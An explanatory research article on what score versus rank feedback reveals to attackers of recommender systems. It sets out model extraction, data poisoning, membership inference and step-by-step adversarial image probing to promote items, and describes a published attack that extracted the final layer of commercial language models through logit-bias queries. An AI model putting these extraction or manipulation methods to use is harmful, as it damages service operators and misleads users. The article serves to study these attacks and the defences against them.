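# Score feedback and rank feedback in recommender systems: what each reveals to an attacker

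## Scores, ranked lists and black-box access

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large catalogue, such as films, products, songs or job adverts, that a particular user is likely to want. Nearly all of these systems compute a number for each pairing of a user with an item, called the item's *score* for that user. They then sort the items by score and show the user the top of the list.

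Some recommender systems return only a ranked list of items, which is *rank feedback*. Others also return each item's score, which is *score feedback*. The difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to manipulate the system, copy it, or find out whose data went into it, because an outsider usually has only the output to work with.

### From a viewing history to a list

Suppose a catalogue has seven films, each described by a vector of two numbers. Ana has watched two of them, with vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3). A crude recommender could describe her by their average, (0.8, 0.2). To score a film she has not seen, it multiplies the first numbers in her vector and the film's, multiplies the second numbers, and adds the results. Film P, at (0.9, 0.2), gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Film Q (0.8, 0.5) gets 0.74, film R (0.5, 0.5) gets 0.50, film S (0.3, 0.8) gets 0.40 and film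 T (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.26.

The *full ranking* of the films Ana has not seen is P, Q, R, S, T, from best to worst. If the screen has room for three films, the system cuts the ranking at k = 3 and shows P, Q, R, which is a *top-k list*. Ana does not find out that P scored only 0.02 higher than Q while Q scored 0.24 higher than R, or that S and T exist.

The film vectors in this example were made up, and averaging is a poor way to describe a person. *Matrix factorisation*, the classic method, learns both user and item vectors from data. The data form a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each item, almost all of it blank because each user has rated only a tiny part of the catalogue. The method gives every user u a vector w_u and every item i a vector w_i, and training adjusts them until the inner product w_u · w_i (the multiply-and-add sum from the example) comes close to the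 recorded ratings. The same inner product then fills in the blanks. Real vectors have many more than two numbers, and the numbers need not mean anything a person could name. Systems that predict star ratings often add corrections for popular films and generous raters. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) splits a rating into the film's common appeal, the member's generosity with stars, noise, and the personal match between film and member, which the inner product estimates.

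*Sequential recommenders* predict a person's next action from the order of their recent ones. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) uses three well-known designs. NARM processes the sequence with a recurrent neural network and an attention module. SASRec uses a transformer that draws only on earlier items in the sequence, while BERT4Rec uses one that draws on items in both directions and is trained to fill in masked items. All three compute a score for every item. Because a sequential model takes a history directly as input, an attacker can submit a different history and get a different list at once, whereas plain matrix factorisation has to learn a vector for a new user before it can score any items for them.

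He, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* that some newer recommenders use a large language model to write their recommendations as text. Such a system doesn't have to compute a score for each item.

### Levels of output

The same five scores can leave the system in several forms.

| Output | What an outsider sees for Ana |
|---|---|
| Exact scores for any item | Ask about T, get 0.26; ask about S, get 0.40 |
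| Exact scores for the top k | P 0.76, Q 0.74, R 0.50 |
| Rounded scores for the top k | P 0.8, Q 0.7, R 0.5 |
| Full ranking | P, Q, R, S, T |
| Top-k list | P, Q, R |
| Unordered set | P, Q and R, in no meaningful order |

The rows run roughly from most to least revealing, but the order of the middle rows depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who can get the exact score of any item can work out everything in the rows below. Exact scores for the top three items reveal that P and Q are nearly tied, which the full ranking hides, but only the full ranking shows whether S beats T. The top-three scores don't help an attacker who wants to lift T from the bottom of the catalogue, because T isn't among them.

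An item missing from a list did not necessarily score low. He and colleagues define the list as the k best items out of a *candidate set*, and an item can drop out of that set before scoring starts. Amazon Personalize, for example, is a recommendation service that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents to other companies. According to AWS's *Real-time item recommendations in Amazon Personalize*, a shop can filter out products the customer has already bought and can insert promotions. The service may also explore by mixing in items it has little data on, and if a filter removes too much, it may fill the gap with popular items that have no score for that user. With one of its current models, the response includes a reason beside such items, but a shopper who sees only the products on the page cannot tell them from the rest.

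### Access, budgets and goals

With *white-box access*, an attacker can read the model's parameters and so calculate exactly how a small change to the input would move a score. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) attack recommenders that use product photos. They run a white-box version only to find the upper limit of what an attack could do, and reasonably call white-box access an unrealistic assumption in general. With *black-box access*, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters or training data.

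Black-box attackers still tend to know something about the system, and what they know can differ greatly between attacks. Cohen and colleagues assume no knowledge of the recommender itself, but they assume the attacker has the image-recognition network that feeds it, since such networks are public. Yue and colleagues withhold the weights, the training data and the popularity of the items. In their main experiments the attacker still knows the type of model, but they drop that assumption in a separate test.

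Each attempt also takes an attacker money or time, or risks detection. The *query budget* is the number of inputs an attacker can send before one of these stops them. Researchers count it in different units, and the choice matters. Yue and colleagues count each input sequence as one unit and mostly allow 5,000, but their target returns a new top-100 list after every item in the sequence. On MovieLens-1M, a standard set of film ratings, the sequences are 200 items long, so a budget of 5,000 yields about a million lists. On their other two datasets, where sequences are 50 items long, it yields about 250,000.

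Cohen and colleagues count uploads of an altered photo. Their standard attack on a specific user makes 32 variants of the picture at each of 20 steps, or 640 uploads for one item. When they attack a broad population, they also check how the item is doing with many mock users before each step. Those checks add queries but no uploads, so the count excludes them. The figures 640 and 5,000 do not measure the same effort and should not be compared as if they did.

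As for what the attacker wants, the literature deals with four main aims:

- Promoting an item means lifting it up other people's lists, for instance by altering its photo. The item is the *pushed item*.
- Planting fake profiles usually serves the same commercial end by another route. The attacker creates accounts whose invented ratings or clicks distort the model when it next trains. Older papers call this shilling, newer ones data poisoning.
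- *Model extraction* means training a *surrogate model*, the attacker's own imitation of the target, on the answers that the target gives to queries.
- *Membership inference* means deciding whether a person's data, or one single interaction such as a purchase, was part of the training set.

Yue and colleagues first extract a surrogate of the target model, then use it to design promotions and fake profiles. The target in their experiments never shows scores, but the attacker can read all of the surrogate's scores.

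### Two measures of success

*Hit Ratio@k*, or HR@k, measures promotion. Let S be the set of user-item pairs under attack. Then

HR@k = (number of pairs in S whose item reaches the user's top k) ÷ (number of pairs in S).

Suppose an attacker pushes film T to Ana and nine other people, and T then appears in the top three for four of them. The hit ratio, HR@3, is 0.4. It counts only items that reach the top of the list, so if T climbs from place 400,000 to place 21, HR@20 does not change. Cohen and colleagues tested two naive methods that used the picture of a best-selling product. These raised items by thousands of places on average, but the hit ratio stayed close to zero.

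Yue and colleagues also report a hit rate, but theirs measures a recommender's accuracy, meaning how often the item a user really chose next appears in the model's top k. To save time, they rank that item against only 100 others, drawn at random, so chance alone would put it in the top 10 about 10% of the time. In the larger of Cohen and colleagues' two catalogues, which has 455,412 clothing items, a randomly ordered list would put a given product in the top 20 about four times in 100,000. A hit rate of 0.2 would be alarming there, at thousands of times the chance rate, even though it would be a weak result in Yue and colleagues' test, at only about twice the chance rate.

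*Agreement@k*, or Agr@k, measures extraction. Write B for the target's top k and W for the surrogate's. Then

Agr@k = (number of items in both B and W) ÷ k.

If the target gives Ana P, Q, R and the surrogate gives R, P, S, they share two items out of three and Agr@3 is 0.67. Order inside the top k does not count, so a surrogate that returned R, Q, P would have an Agr@3 of 1. Agr@1 is stricter because the two models must put the same item first. Neither version measures how closely the surrogate's scores match the target's, or whether the rankings agree below the top k.

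### What recommendation services send to their customers

Companies that do not want to build a recommender can rent one. Their servers send requests over an API (an interface for programs) and get recommendations back. Two large services of this kind supply scores.

AWS added scores to Amazon Personalize on 6 April 2020, according to AWS's *Amazon Personalize now provides scores for recommended items* (2020). AWS's *Introducing recommendation scores in Amazon Personalize* suggests commercial uses that a list without scores does not support. A shop might drop any item that scores less than half as much as the best one, send a special notification when an item scores above 0.2, or re-rank the list to make room for sponsored products.

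The formula is close to matrix factorisation. The service takes the inner product of a user vector and an item vector, and then rescales:

score(u, i) = exp(w_u · w_i) ÷ Σ_j exp(w_u · w_j),

where the sum runs over all items that receive a score. Every score lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to 1, so in a catalogue of 10,000 films the average is 0.0001 and even the favourite may look tiny. The call returns 25 items by default and at most 500, sorted by score, as AWS's *GetRecommendations* specifies. In the terms of the table above, that is exact scores for the top k. Not every product in the range supplies them: AWS shows no scores for its recommenders for preset use cases, or for its similar-items and popularity models.

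AWS's *Getting a personalized ranking (custom resources)* describes a second call that reveals more. The caller names the items and the service scores only those, so the scores add up to 1 over the caller's own list. AWS's sample output for one user and four items is 0.4897564, 0.265899, 0.165578 and 0.078766. Dividing one score by another cancels the sum in the formula, and the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two inner products, here about 0.61 for the top two items. A caller who kept one reference item in every request could therefore put the whole catalogue on a common scale, up to a constant for each user. A commercial product is unlikely to come much closer to providing "exact scores for any item", although an item missing from the latest training run gets a score of 0.

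Google's recommendation service for retailers returns products in ranked order, and callers can also request a score for each one, according to Google Cloud's *PredictResponse*. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference entry for the prediction call, defines the score as the probability that the user will click on or buy the product. Google's client library caps a request at 100 results.

All of this goes to the *operator*, the company that runs the shop or site. According to Google Cloud's *Get recommendations*, callers should use a service account with the role "Retail Viewer" or above, which members of the public do not have. According to Google Cloud's *Frequently asked questions*, the API supplies product IDs and metadata, and the operator has to write the code that displays them. The operator therefore decides whether a score reaches the shopper's browser. An operator who forwarded the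 entire response, including the scores, would make them public, possibly without noticing.

The view from a storefront can be much narrower, as it is at BigCommerce, a company that hosts online shops and offers them Google's recommender. According to BigCommerce's *Product Recommendation Requests*, a response contains five to fifteen products, with no paging to get more. Someone with the retailer's credentials may therefore get exact scores for 100 products, while everyone else gets a dozen products from the same underlying model. A rogue employee may learn more than a dishonest seller, even if both have "black-box access".

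### What reaches the person at the screen

MovieLens, a film site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, is the clearest example of a recommender that shows its scores publicly. Its home page opens with eight "top picks", and *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a display that shows each film's poster, title and predicted rating for that user. Anyone with an account gets score feedback by logging in.

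MovieLens scores are also available in bulk. GroupLens, the research group that runs the site, has released the recommendations that some MovieLens members saw between March 2023 and May 2024, each with the rating predicted for that user. The same download contains those members' full rating histories under anonymous IDs. An outsider can therefore study inputs and scores together without querying the site.

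These scores can be useful to an attacker even when they are poor predictions. Chen and colleagues found that MovieLens's predicted ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ratings that members later gave, compared with 0.69 for the members' own guesses. But an inaccurate prediction still shows what the model computed about a user, and the attacker wants to learn about the model. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people shifted their ratings towards the prediction they were shown, so displaying a score can affect the data that the system learns from.

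Netflix has moved the other way. In 2017 it replaced the stars beside each title with a percentage, a rounded score that Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* described as a prediction from the member's own viewing habits, not a measure of general popularity. The percentage was still there in April 2022, when the entertainment site LADbible quoted the explanation of it from Netflix's *How to rate TV shows and movies*. Early in 2024 a Netflix representative said the company was "likely" to remove it and give more prominence to descriptive tags, according to TechRadar's *Netflix might drop its movie and show recommendations for genre tags*. The motive was to help people choose, not to improve security. The newer text of *How to rate TV shows and movies* describes a double thumbs-up icon that may appear on a title if Netflix thinks it is a good match, which reveals at most one bit of information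 about the title's score.

Members can still see the order of recommendations. Netflix says it puts its strongest recommendations at the top of the page and at the left of each row (the right for members who use Arabic or Hebrew). A member therefore sees several short rankings, but cannot reliably compare a title at the end of the first row with one at the start of the second.

### What the attack papers assume

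Most of the research treats rank feedback as the norm. Cohen and colleagues design one attack for systems that reveal scores and another for systems that reveal only rankings, which they call the more common situation. In practice, according to He and colleagues, a black-box attacker may see only top-k lists. Yue and colleagues write that APIs generally provide only rankings. That is too strong for commercial recommendation APIs, since Amazon's and Google's both supply scores, but it describes well what shoppers and viewers see, with MovieLens as the exception.

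The assumption about list length, k, is more doubtful than the assumption that scores are hidden. Cohen and colleagues' main ranking attack needs the pushed item's position anywhere in the full ranking, and no interface described above returns that for a catalogue of several hundred thousand products. Their version for partial rankings assumes that the attacker sees the top 1%, or about 4,550 items in the clothing catalogue, which is nine times the maximum Amazon Personalize returns in one call. Yue and colleagues' top-100 list matches the cap in Google's library but is at least six times as long as any list a BigCommerce storefront receives. A patient attacker with an ordinary account might collect lists of that length on a site with endless scrolling, but a page with a dozen products would reveal far less than these experiments assume.

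## What scores reveal that ranks do not

Suppose two recommenders score the same five films for Ana. The first is the crude one from the earlier example, and the second uses a different model.

| Film | First recommender | Second recommender |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Q | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| S | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| T | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Both systems show her the films in the order P, Q, R, S, T. In the first, P and Q are nearly tied and the rest score much lower. In the second, P scores much higher than the others, and the next three films are nearly tied. Someone who wants to lift S into the top three has to add more than 0.10 to its score in the first system and just over 0.01 in the second, but cannot tell from the ranking which amount is needed.

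Applying any increasing function to all of one user's scores leaves that user's ranking unchanged. In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) call such functions order-preserving and give the example of softmax, which Amazon Personalize uses to rescale scores. Adding 5 to every score changes the offset, doubling every score changes the scale, and squaring positive scores changes the relative gaps, but the films stay in the same order. The function can also differ between users, so film P may rank first for both Ana and Ben but suit Ana far better.

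Rankings also don't show score changes that are too small to alter the order. If T's score rises from 0.26 to 0.39, T is still last. An attacker with score feedback sees the 0.13 gain immediately, which helps when testing many slightly altered product photos to find which changes raise the score.

### Recovering item vectors from scores

Ohsaka and Togashi call recommenders that score by inner product *dot-product models*. These include matrix factorisation and many neural recommenders, since even an elaborate network often ends by multiplying a user vector with item vectors. An outsider can exploit the structure of exact scores from such a model.

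The scores form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. If the vectors have d numbers each, at most d rows of the table are independent, and every other row is a weighted sum of those. In linear algebra, the number of independent rows is the table's *rank*, which is unrelated to an item's rank in a list.

Take d = 2. Ana's vector is (0.8, 0.2), as before. Ben's is (0.2, 0.6) and Cleo's is (0.6, 0.7). With the film vectors from the earlier example, the table is:

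| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Cleo | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

An attacker who knows none of the vectors collects all of Ana's and Ben's scores, but only Cleo's scores for P and Q. Cleo's row must be a times Ana's plus b times Ben's, so

0.76a + 0.30b = 0.68
0.74a + 0.46b = 0.83.

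The solution is a = 0.5 and b = 1. Half of Ana's row plus all of Ben's gives 0.65, 0.74 and 0.69 for R, S and T. These are Cleo's true scores, which the attacker has found without requesting them. If every further user's row is also a mixture of these two, the attacker can conclude that d is 2.

The larger the catalogue, the more scores an attacker can work out without observing them. Ohsaka and Togashi report an embedding size of d = 200 for a matrix factorisation baseline. At that size, with 10,000 items, an attacker first needs every score for 200 sufficiently different users. After that, 200 well-chosen scores for any other user are enough to calculate that user's remaining 9,800.

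The attacker can also get item vectors from the same table by using the columns for Ana and Ben as coordinates, so that P is (0.76, 0.30), Q is (0.74, 0.46) and so on. These are not the true vectors (P's is (0.9, 0.2)), but every inner product is correct if Ana's vector is changed to (1, 0), Ben's to (0, 1) and Cleo's to (0.5, 1). For any invertible matrix A, replacing each item vector w_i with A w_i and each user vector w_u with (Aᵀ)⁻¹ w_u leaves all the scores unchanged. The attacker therefore can't distinguish the two versions with any number of queries, but doesn't need to when training a surrogate model, because both predict the same scores.

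This works only if the attacker's accounts are varied enough. If they all like the same kind of film, their rows may span fewer than d dimensions, and the attacker will then underestimate d. The model must also stay the same while the attacker collects the scores. If the scores are rounded, the equations are only approximate.

Real systems' additions to the inner product are less of an obstacle. Correcting for each film's popularity and each member's generosity raises the limit on the table's rank from d to d + 2. Softmax scores, such as those from Amazon Personalize, don't raise the limit if the attacker compares every film with one reference film, but the recovered vectors then describe each film relative to the reference film.

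### The precedent in language models

In 2024 two groups used this argument against commercial language models. The last layer of such a model resembles a recommender because it multiplies one vector that summarises the text so far with a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary, producing scores called logits. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent random prompts, stacked the resulting logits in a table and ran a singular value decomposition, which finds how many independent directions a table contains. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped growing at 2,048, the true length of the summary vector. For five of the six open models tested, the estimate was within one of the official length. For GPT-2 Small the attack returned 757 instead of the official 768, because the model turned out to use only 757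 dimensions in practice.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and let callers add a chosen amount, called a *logit bias*, to the logits of particular tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, then calculated each token's logit relative to the reference. For under $20, they recovered the whole final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to a linear map, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a very similar method at the same time and published an estimate of about 4,096 for that model.

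After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The changes were of the kind that the paper recommends, such as refusing requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack ten times cheaper when allowed.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can still recover logits when the interface returns only the top token, without probabilities, as long as it accepts a bias. The attacker raises a token's bias until the interface returns that token. The bias needed is the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit and recovered 18 bits of precision, compared with a quarter of a query per logit and 23 bits when log-probabilities were available.

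The equivalent for Ana would be to raise S's score by known amounts until S overtakes R. That would happen once the total increase was just over 0.10, so the attacker would have measured the gap from rank feedback alone. Recommenders don't normally let anyone raise a score by a known amount. A seller can change a photo, and a fake user can add a rating, but neither knows in advance how far the change will move the score, so this part of the attack doesn't carry over directly.

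Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested the recovery on imprecise scores by adding random noise to the logits of a toy model with 64 hidden dimensions. The attack still found the correct dimension at every noise level, even when the noise was about as large as the logits, though the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. One toy model is weak evidence about a commercial recommender, but the result suggests that noisy scores would conceal the item vectors well before they concealed d.

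### How much order alone recovers

A single ranking reveals much less than a row of scores, but many rankings together can reveal a lot. If Ana's list puts P above Q, then w_Ana · (w_P − w_Q) is positive, so her vector lies on one side of a particular line through the origin (a plane or hyperplane in higher dimensions). Further comparisons rule out more directions for her vector.

Suppose an attacker knows the film vectors and wants to find Ana's vector. Two exact scores are enough to calculate it. The order P, Q, R, S, T only narrows its direction to a range of 108 degrees. Adding a sixth film, U, at (0.4, 1.0) narrows the range to 7 degrees, because Ana's score of 0.52 for U ranks it between Q and R. The length of her vector stays unknown however many films the catalogue has, because doubling the vector doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged.

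*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) proves that the fan shrinks to a single direction as the number of items grows, provided that all vectors have length one and the items densely fill some patch of the sphere. In two dimensions the patch has to cover half the circle, as a counterexample in the paper shows. If films are spread over an arc of 160 degrees, with one user at the end of the arc and another 10 degrees beyond it, both users rank the films from the near end to the far end, so their lists are identical no matter how many films there are.

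The problem is harder when the attacker has only rankings and knows neither the users' vectors nor the items'. As more users provide complete, error-free rankings, the rankings come to determine all the vectors, up to a rotation or reflection applied to all of them together. This result requires the users' vectors to densely fill a patch of the sphere, and the items' vectors, both true and reconstructed, to densely fill the whole sphere.

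Reconstructing points from comparisons in this way is called *ordinal embedding*, and most of the theory concerns systems that rank items by distance, nearest first. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, show that users' rankings there fix the positions of both users and items up to a similarity transformation (any combination of rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling). The result assumes infinite data and requires the region that the users fill to overlap with the region that the items fill, along with some further conditions on shape. For comparisons among a single set of points, *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) gives a rate at which the reconstruction approaches the truth as points are added, the first that its author knew of.

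Ordinary matrix factorisation falls between these results, because it ranks by inner product and its item vectors differ in length. The nearest case has users on the sphere and items anywhere, and Coda and Arias-Castro leave open whether rankings determine the vectors there. Even if they do, rankings would reveal less than scores, because adding the same vector c to every item shifts all of user u's scores by w_u · c and leaves every ranking unchanged. Rankings can therefore determine the item vectors at best up to an invertible linear map and a shift, and they never reveal the length of a user's vector, while exact scores leave only the linear map undetermined. The theorem for the sphere leaves less undetermined than that only because it assumes the lengths from the start.

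A real attacker has a limited number of lists, so the amount of data needed also matters. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Neeman and colleagues (2015) study rank-r tables of scores for M users and N items, using only comparisons such as "this user prefers item j to item k". They show that about r(1 + N/M) comparisons per user are enough to predict the remaining preferences, up to constants and a factor of log²(M + N), and that no method can succeed with fewer than about r(1 + N/M). Learning each user's preferences separately would take about rN log N comparisons. They note that their requirement essentially matches the one for numerical ratings, so predicting preferences from comparisons instead of ratings takes little extra data.

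An attacker with top-k lists should not expect to do so well, because Park and colleagues assume that the comparisons are spread fairly evenly over the items. A top-10 list from 10,000 items implies 99,945 comparisons, but each listed item takes part in 9,999 of them and each unlisted item in only 10. The list does not show how unlisted items compare with each other.

They also assume that the answers are partly random, so that the probability of preferring j to k depends on the gap between the two scores. With Ana's original scores, she would choose P over Q 50.5% of the time and Q over R 56% of the time under their formula. Repeated answers would therefore reveal the gaps. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2014) uses the same model of choice and offers guarantees for recovering the table of preferences itself from a finite sample. This model suits people,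 who waver between close options. But a recommender that always puts P above Q reveals the order more clearly and gives no information about the gap, however often the attacker asks.

*Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016) explains why a limited number of comparisons can be enough to recover relative distances. The table of distances between n points in d dimensions has n² entries but at most n(d + 2) degrees of freedom, so most entries follow from the others.

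Some outputs reveal more than ranks but less than scores. A site might display a "match percentage" that is an unknown increasing function of the inner product, with the same function for everyone. *Matrix Completion Under Monotonic Single Index Models* (2015) proposes an algorithm for filling in a table of such values. The simple method above doesn't work here, because the function can raise the table's matrix rank. For example, the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) are multiples of each other, but their exponentials are not. The attacker can still compare values between users, which rank feedback doesn't allow, because 90% means the same for Ana as for Ben.

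### Counting the bits

We can also compare outputs by counting the possible values of each. An output with 2ᵇ possible values carries at most b bits. A catalogue of 10,000 items has 10,000 × 9,999 × … × 9,991 possible ordered top-10 lists, or about 2¹³³, so one such list carries at most about 133 bits.

If the system adds a whole-percent score from 0 to 100 to each of the ten items, the scores carry about 45 more bits. Ten free choices from 101 values would carry 67 bits, but the list is already sorted, so the scores can only fall or stay level from one item to the next.

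| Output for one user, 10,000 items | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Unordered set of 10 items | 111 bits |
| Ordered top-10 list | 133 bits |
| Top-10 list with whole-percent scores | 178 bits |
| Top-10 list with scores from 0 to 1, to seven decimals | 344 bits |
| Full ranking, if any order is possible | 118,458 bits |

By this measure, most of the information in a top-10 list comes from which items are on it. Their order adds 22 bits, and coarse scores add twice that. Precise scores can contain more information than the list itself.

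The last row is far too high for many real models. With five films and d = 2, each of the ten pairs of films defines a dividing line through the origin. These lines cut the plane into at most 20 regions, and all users in the same region get the same ranking, so at most 20 of the 120 conceivable orders can occur. Ohsaka and Togashi extend this argument to d dimensions and show that a dot-product model with fixed item vectors can produce at most n^min(K, 2d) different lists of length K from n items. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for rankings that depend on d weighted features, such as those of a restaurant. Systems that rank by distance allow somewhat more orders. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) gives the number as roughly n²ᵈ/(2ᵈ d!), and its exact formula gives 46 for five films in the plane.

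For 10,000 items and d = 64, the cap on a full ranking is about 1,700 bits, just over 1% of the figure in the table. At d = 4,096, the largest size that Ohsaka and Togashi tested, the cap is about 109,000 bits and barely lowers the figure. The cap doesn't lower the figure for a top-10 list at either size. An attacker who knows the item vectors therefore learns much less from a small model's full ranking than the ranking's length suggests, because most positions follow from the others.

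These figures are upper bounds, and actual outputs reveal less. Popular items appear on many users' lists, so an attacker can guess part of a list before seeing it. In the extreme case, d = 1, Ohsaka and Togashi point out that only two rankings exist, the order of popularity and its reverse. A user's full ranking then gives the attacker one bit of information.

The bit count also doesn't measure how useful the bits are to the attacker. Suppose the pushed item is ranked 4,000th. The top-10 list with percentages carries up to 178 bits, but all the attacker learns directly about the pushed item is that it scored no higher than the tenth item. The pushed item's exact rank would take only 13 bits to state and would be far more useful.

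### A full ranking as a finely graded score

An item's position in a full ranking gives its *quantile*, the share of the catalogue it ranks above. Cohen and colleagues convert position r among N items into a substitute score of 1 − r/N. In their clothing catalogue of 455,412 items, position 1,000 gets a score of 0.9978.

To convert a position into the true score, an attacker would need to know how scores are distributed over the catalogue. Researchers often assume a normal distribution, but an attacker wouldn't know its average or spread. Cohen and colleagues argue that their attack needs neither. It compares slightly altered photos of a single product. Their scores all fall within a narrow stretch of the normal curve, where equal changes in score produce nearly equal changes in position. The unknown offset between score and position cancels because the attack uses only differences between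 scores, and the unknown scale doesn't matter because it uses only the direction of each change. Cohen and colleagues also tested a version that was given the true spread and converted positions through a normal curve, but the simple formula did better. They attribute this to the scores not following the curve exactly.

A full ranking registers smaller score changes where more items have similar scores. Suppose the scores of all 455,412 items follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An item in the middle that gains 0.001 overtakes about 180 others, so its rank reflects changes far too small to show up in a score rounded to two decimals. Around rank 20, where scores are further apart, the same gain moves an item by a twelfth of a place on average, so its rank usually stays the same. Full rankings are therefore most informative about items deep in the catalogue, which a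 top-k list leaves out.

A product's position also depends on the scores of the other products. If the shop adds a film that scores 0.75 for Ana, Q drops from second place to third although its score is still 0.74. New stock, sold-out products and filters can all change a product's position without changing its score. Cohen and colleagues' attack avoids part of this problem because changing one product's photo doesn't affect any other product's score. But the catalogue and the model must still stay the same between probes.

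Softmax scores have the same weakness because they must add up to 1. Q's score is 0.24 among Ana's five films and falls to 0.19 when the sixth film arrives. An attacker with score feedback can correct for the new film by comparing Q's score with a reference film's. With rank feedback, an attacker who sees the whole list can remove the new film and recover the old order, but one who sees only that Q has slipped to third place cannot tell whether Q got worse or a better film arrived.

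## Promoting an item by probing with altered images

An online shop's catalogue can contain millions of items, and the shop rarely photographs them all. Companies such as Amazon therefore let sellers upload their own pictures, and YouTube lets video makers upload their own thumbnails. If the recommender uses these images, a seller can try to alter one so that the product's score rises for people who would otherwise never see it.

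Cohen and colleagues used this situation to compare score feedback with rank feedback. Their attacker uploads slightly altered versions of one product photo, observes how each version changes the product's standing with a mock user, and uses the results to calculate the next alteration. They ran the attack against the same recommenders using scores, the full ranking, or only the top of the ranking as feedback.

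### How a photo changes a score

Recommenders that use pictures usually rely on an image network that somebody else has trained to recognise objects. The recommender passes each photo through this network and keeps the numbers from the second-to-last layer as the photo's *feature vector*. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet, a 50-layer network trained on 1.2 million pictures, whose feature vector has 2,048 numbers. The network stays fixed, and the recommender learns only how to turn features into scores.

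They attacked two recommenders. The first, VBPR (Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking), adds a visual score to the usual inner product of user and item vectors. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, write its formula as

s(u, i) = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u · γ_i + θ_u · (E f_i),

where f_i is the photo's feature vector, E is a learned matrix that compresses it, and θ_u describes the user's visual taste. The second recommender, DeepStyle, also takes the product's category into account.

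In VBPR, the photo affects only the last term of the score, so changing the features by Δf changes the score by exactly g · Δf, where g = Eᵀθ_u. This vector is the *gradient* of the score with respect to the features, the rate at which the score changes as each feature grows. An attacker who knows g knows which features to raise and which to lower.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker with white-box access can calculate how the score responds to every pixel and change each pixel accordingly. If p is the photo and s is the score, one step is

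p_new = p_old + ε · sign(∂s/∂p).

The sign function keeps only whether a pixel should get brighter or darker, and ε sets the size of the change. Cohen and colleagues let each colour value, on a 0 to 255 scale, move by at most 1 per step. They stop after 20 steps because more would begin to give plain backgrounds an unnatural texture. On a standard index of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered photos average 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30.

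A black-box attacker has to estimate ∂s/∂p from outside. Working directly on pixels is expensive: black-box attacks on image classifiers that do so need at least tens of thousands of queries. The chain rule of calculus offers a short cut:

∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂p.

The second factor is how the features respond to the pixels. It depends only on the image network, which is public, so the attacker can calculate it on their own computer. Only the first factor, g, is unknown, and it has 2,048 numbers, far fewer than a photo has pixels.

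Ideally the attacker would change one feature at a time and watch the score. No practical edit does that, since each pixel affects all the features. The attacker instead makes many copies of the photo, each with different faint random noise. For each noisy copy, or *probe*, the attacker calculates the features with the public network and reads the new score from the mock user's recommendations. Every probe yields one linear equation, and together they form the system

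ΔF · g = Δs,

where each row of ΔF holds one probe's feature changes and Δs lists the score changes. With as many independent probes as features, the system has a single solution.

Suppose a photo has just two features and the true gradient, which the attacker does not know, is (0.6, −0.2). Probe A changes the features by (0.01, 0.02) and raises the score by 0.002. Probe B changes them by (0.03, −0.01) and raises the score by 0.020. The attacker solves

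0.01a + 0.02b = 0.002
0.03a − 0.01b = 0.020

and finds a = 0.6 and b = −0.2. Now take a pixel that changes the features by (0.001, 0.004) when it gets one level brighter. By the chain rule, the score would change by 0.6 × 0.001 − 0.2 × 0.004 = −0.0002, so the attacker should darken that pixel. Repeating the sum for every pixel completes one step.

### The same calculation from ranks

An attacker who sees only positions has to infer the score changes from how far the product moves in the ranking. With one competing item for every 0.0005 of score, probe A lifts the product 4 places and probe B lifts it 40. Putting 4 and 40 on the right-hand sides gives a = 1,200 and b = −400, which is the true gradient multiplied by 2,000. Each step uses only signs, so every pixel moves the same way as before. For the pixel above, the sum is −0.4 instead of −0.0002, so the attacker still darkens it.

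Cohen and colleagues replace the score with the item's quantile in the ranking, 1 − r/N, where r is the item's rank and N is the size of the catalogue. In the example, this divides 4 and 40 by N and does not change the direction.

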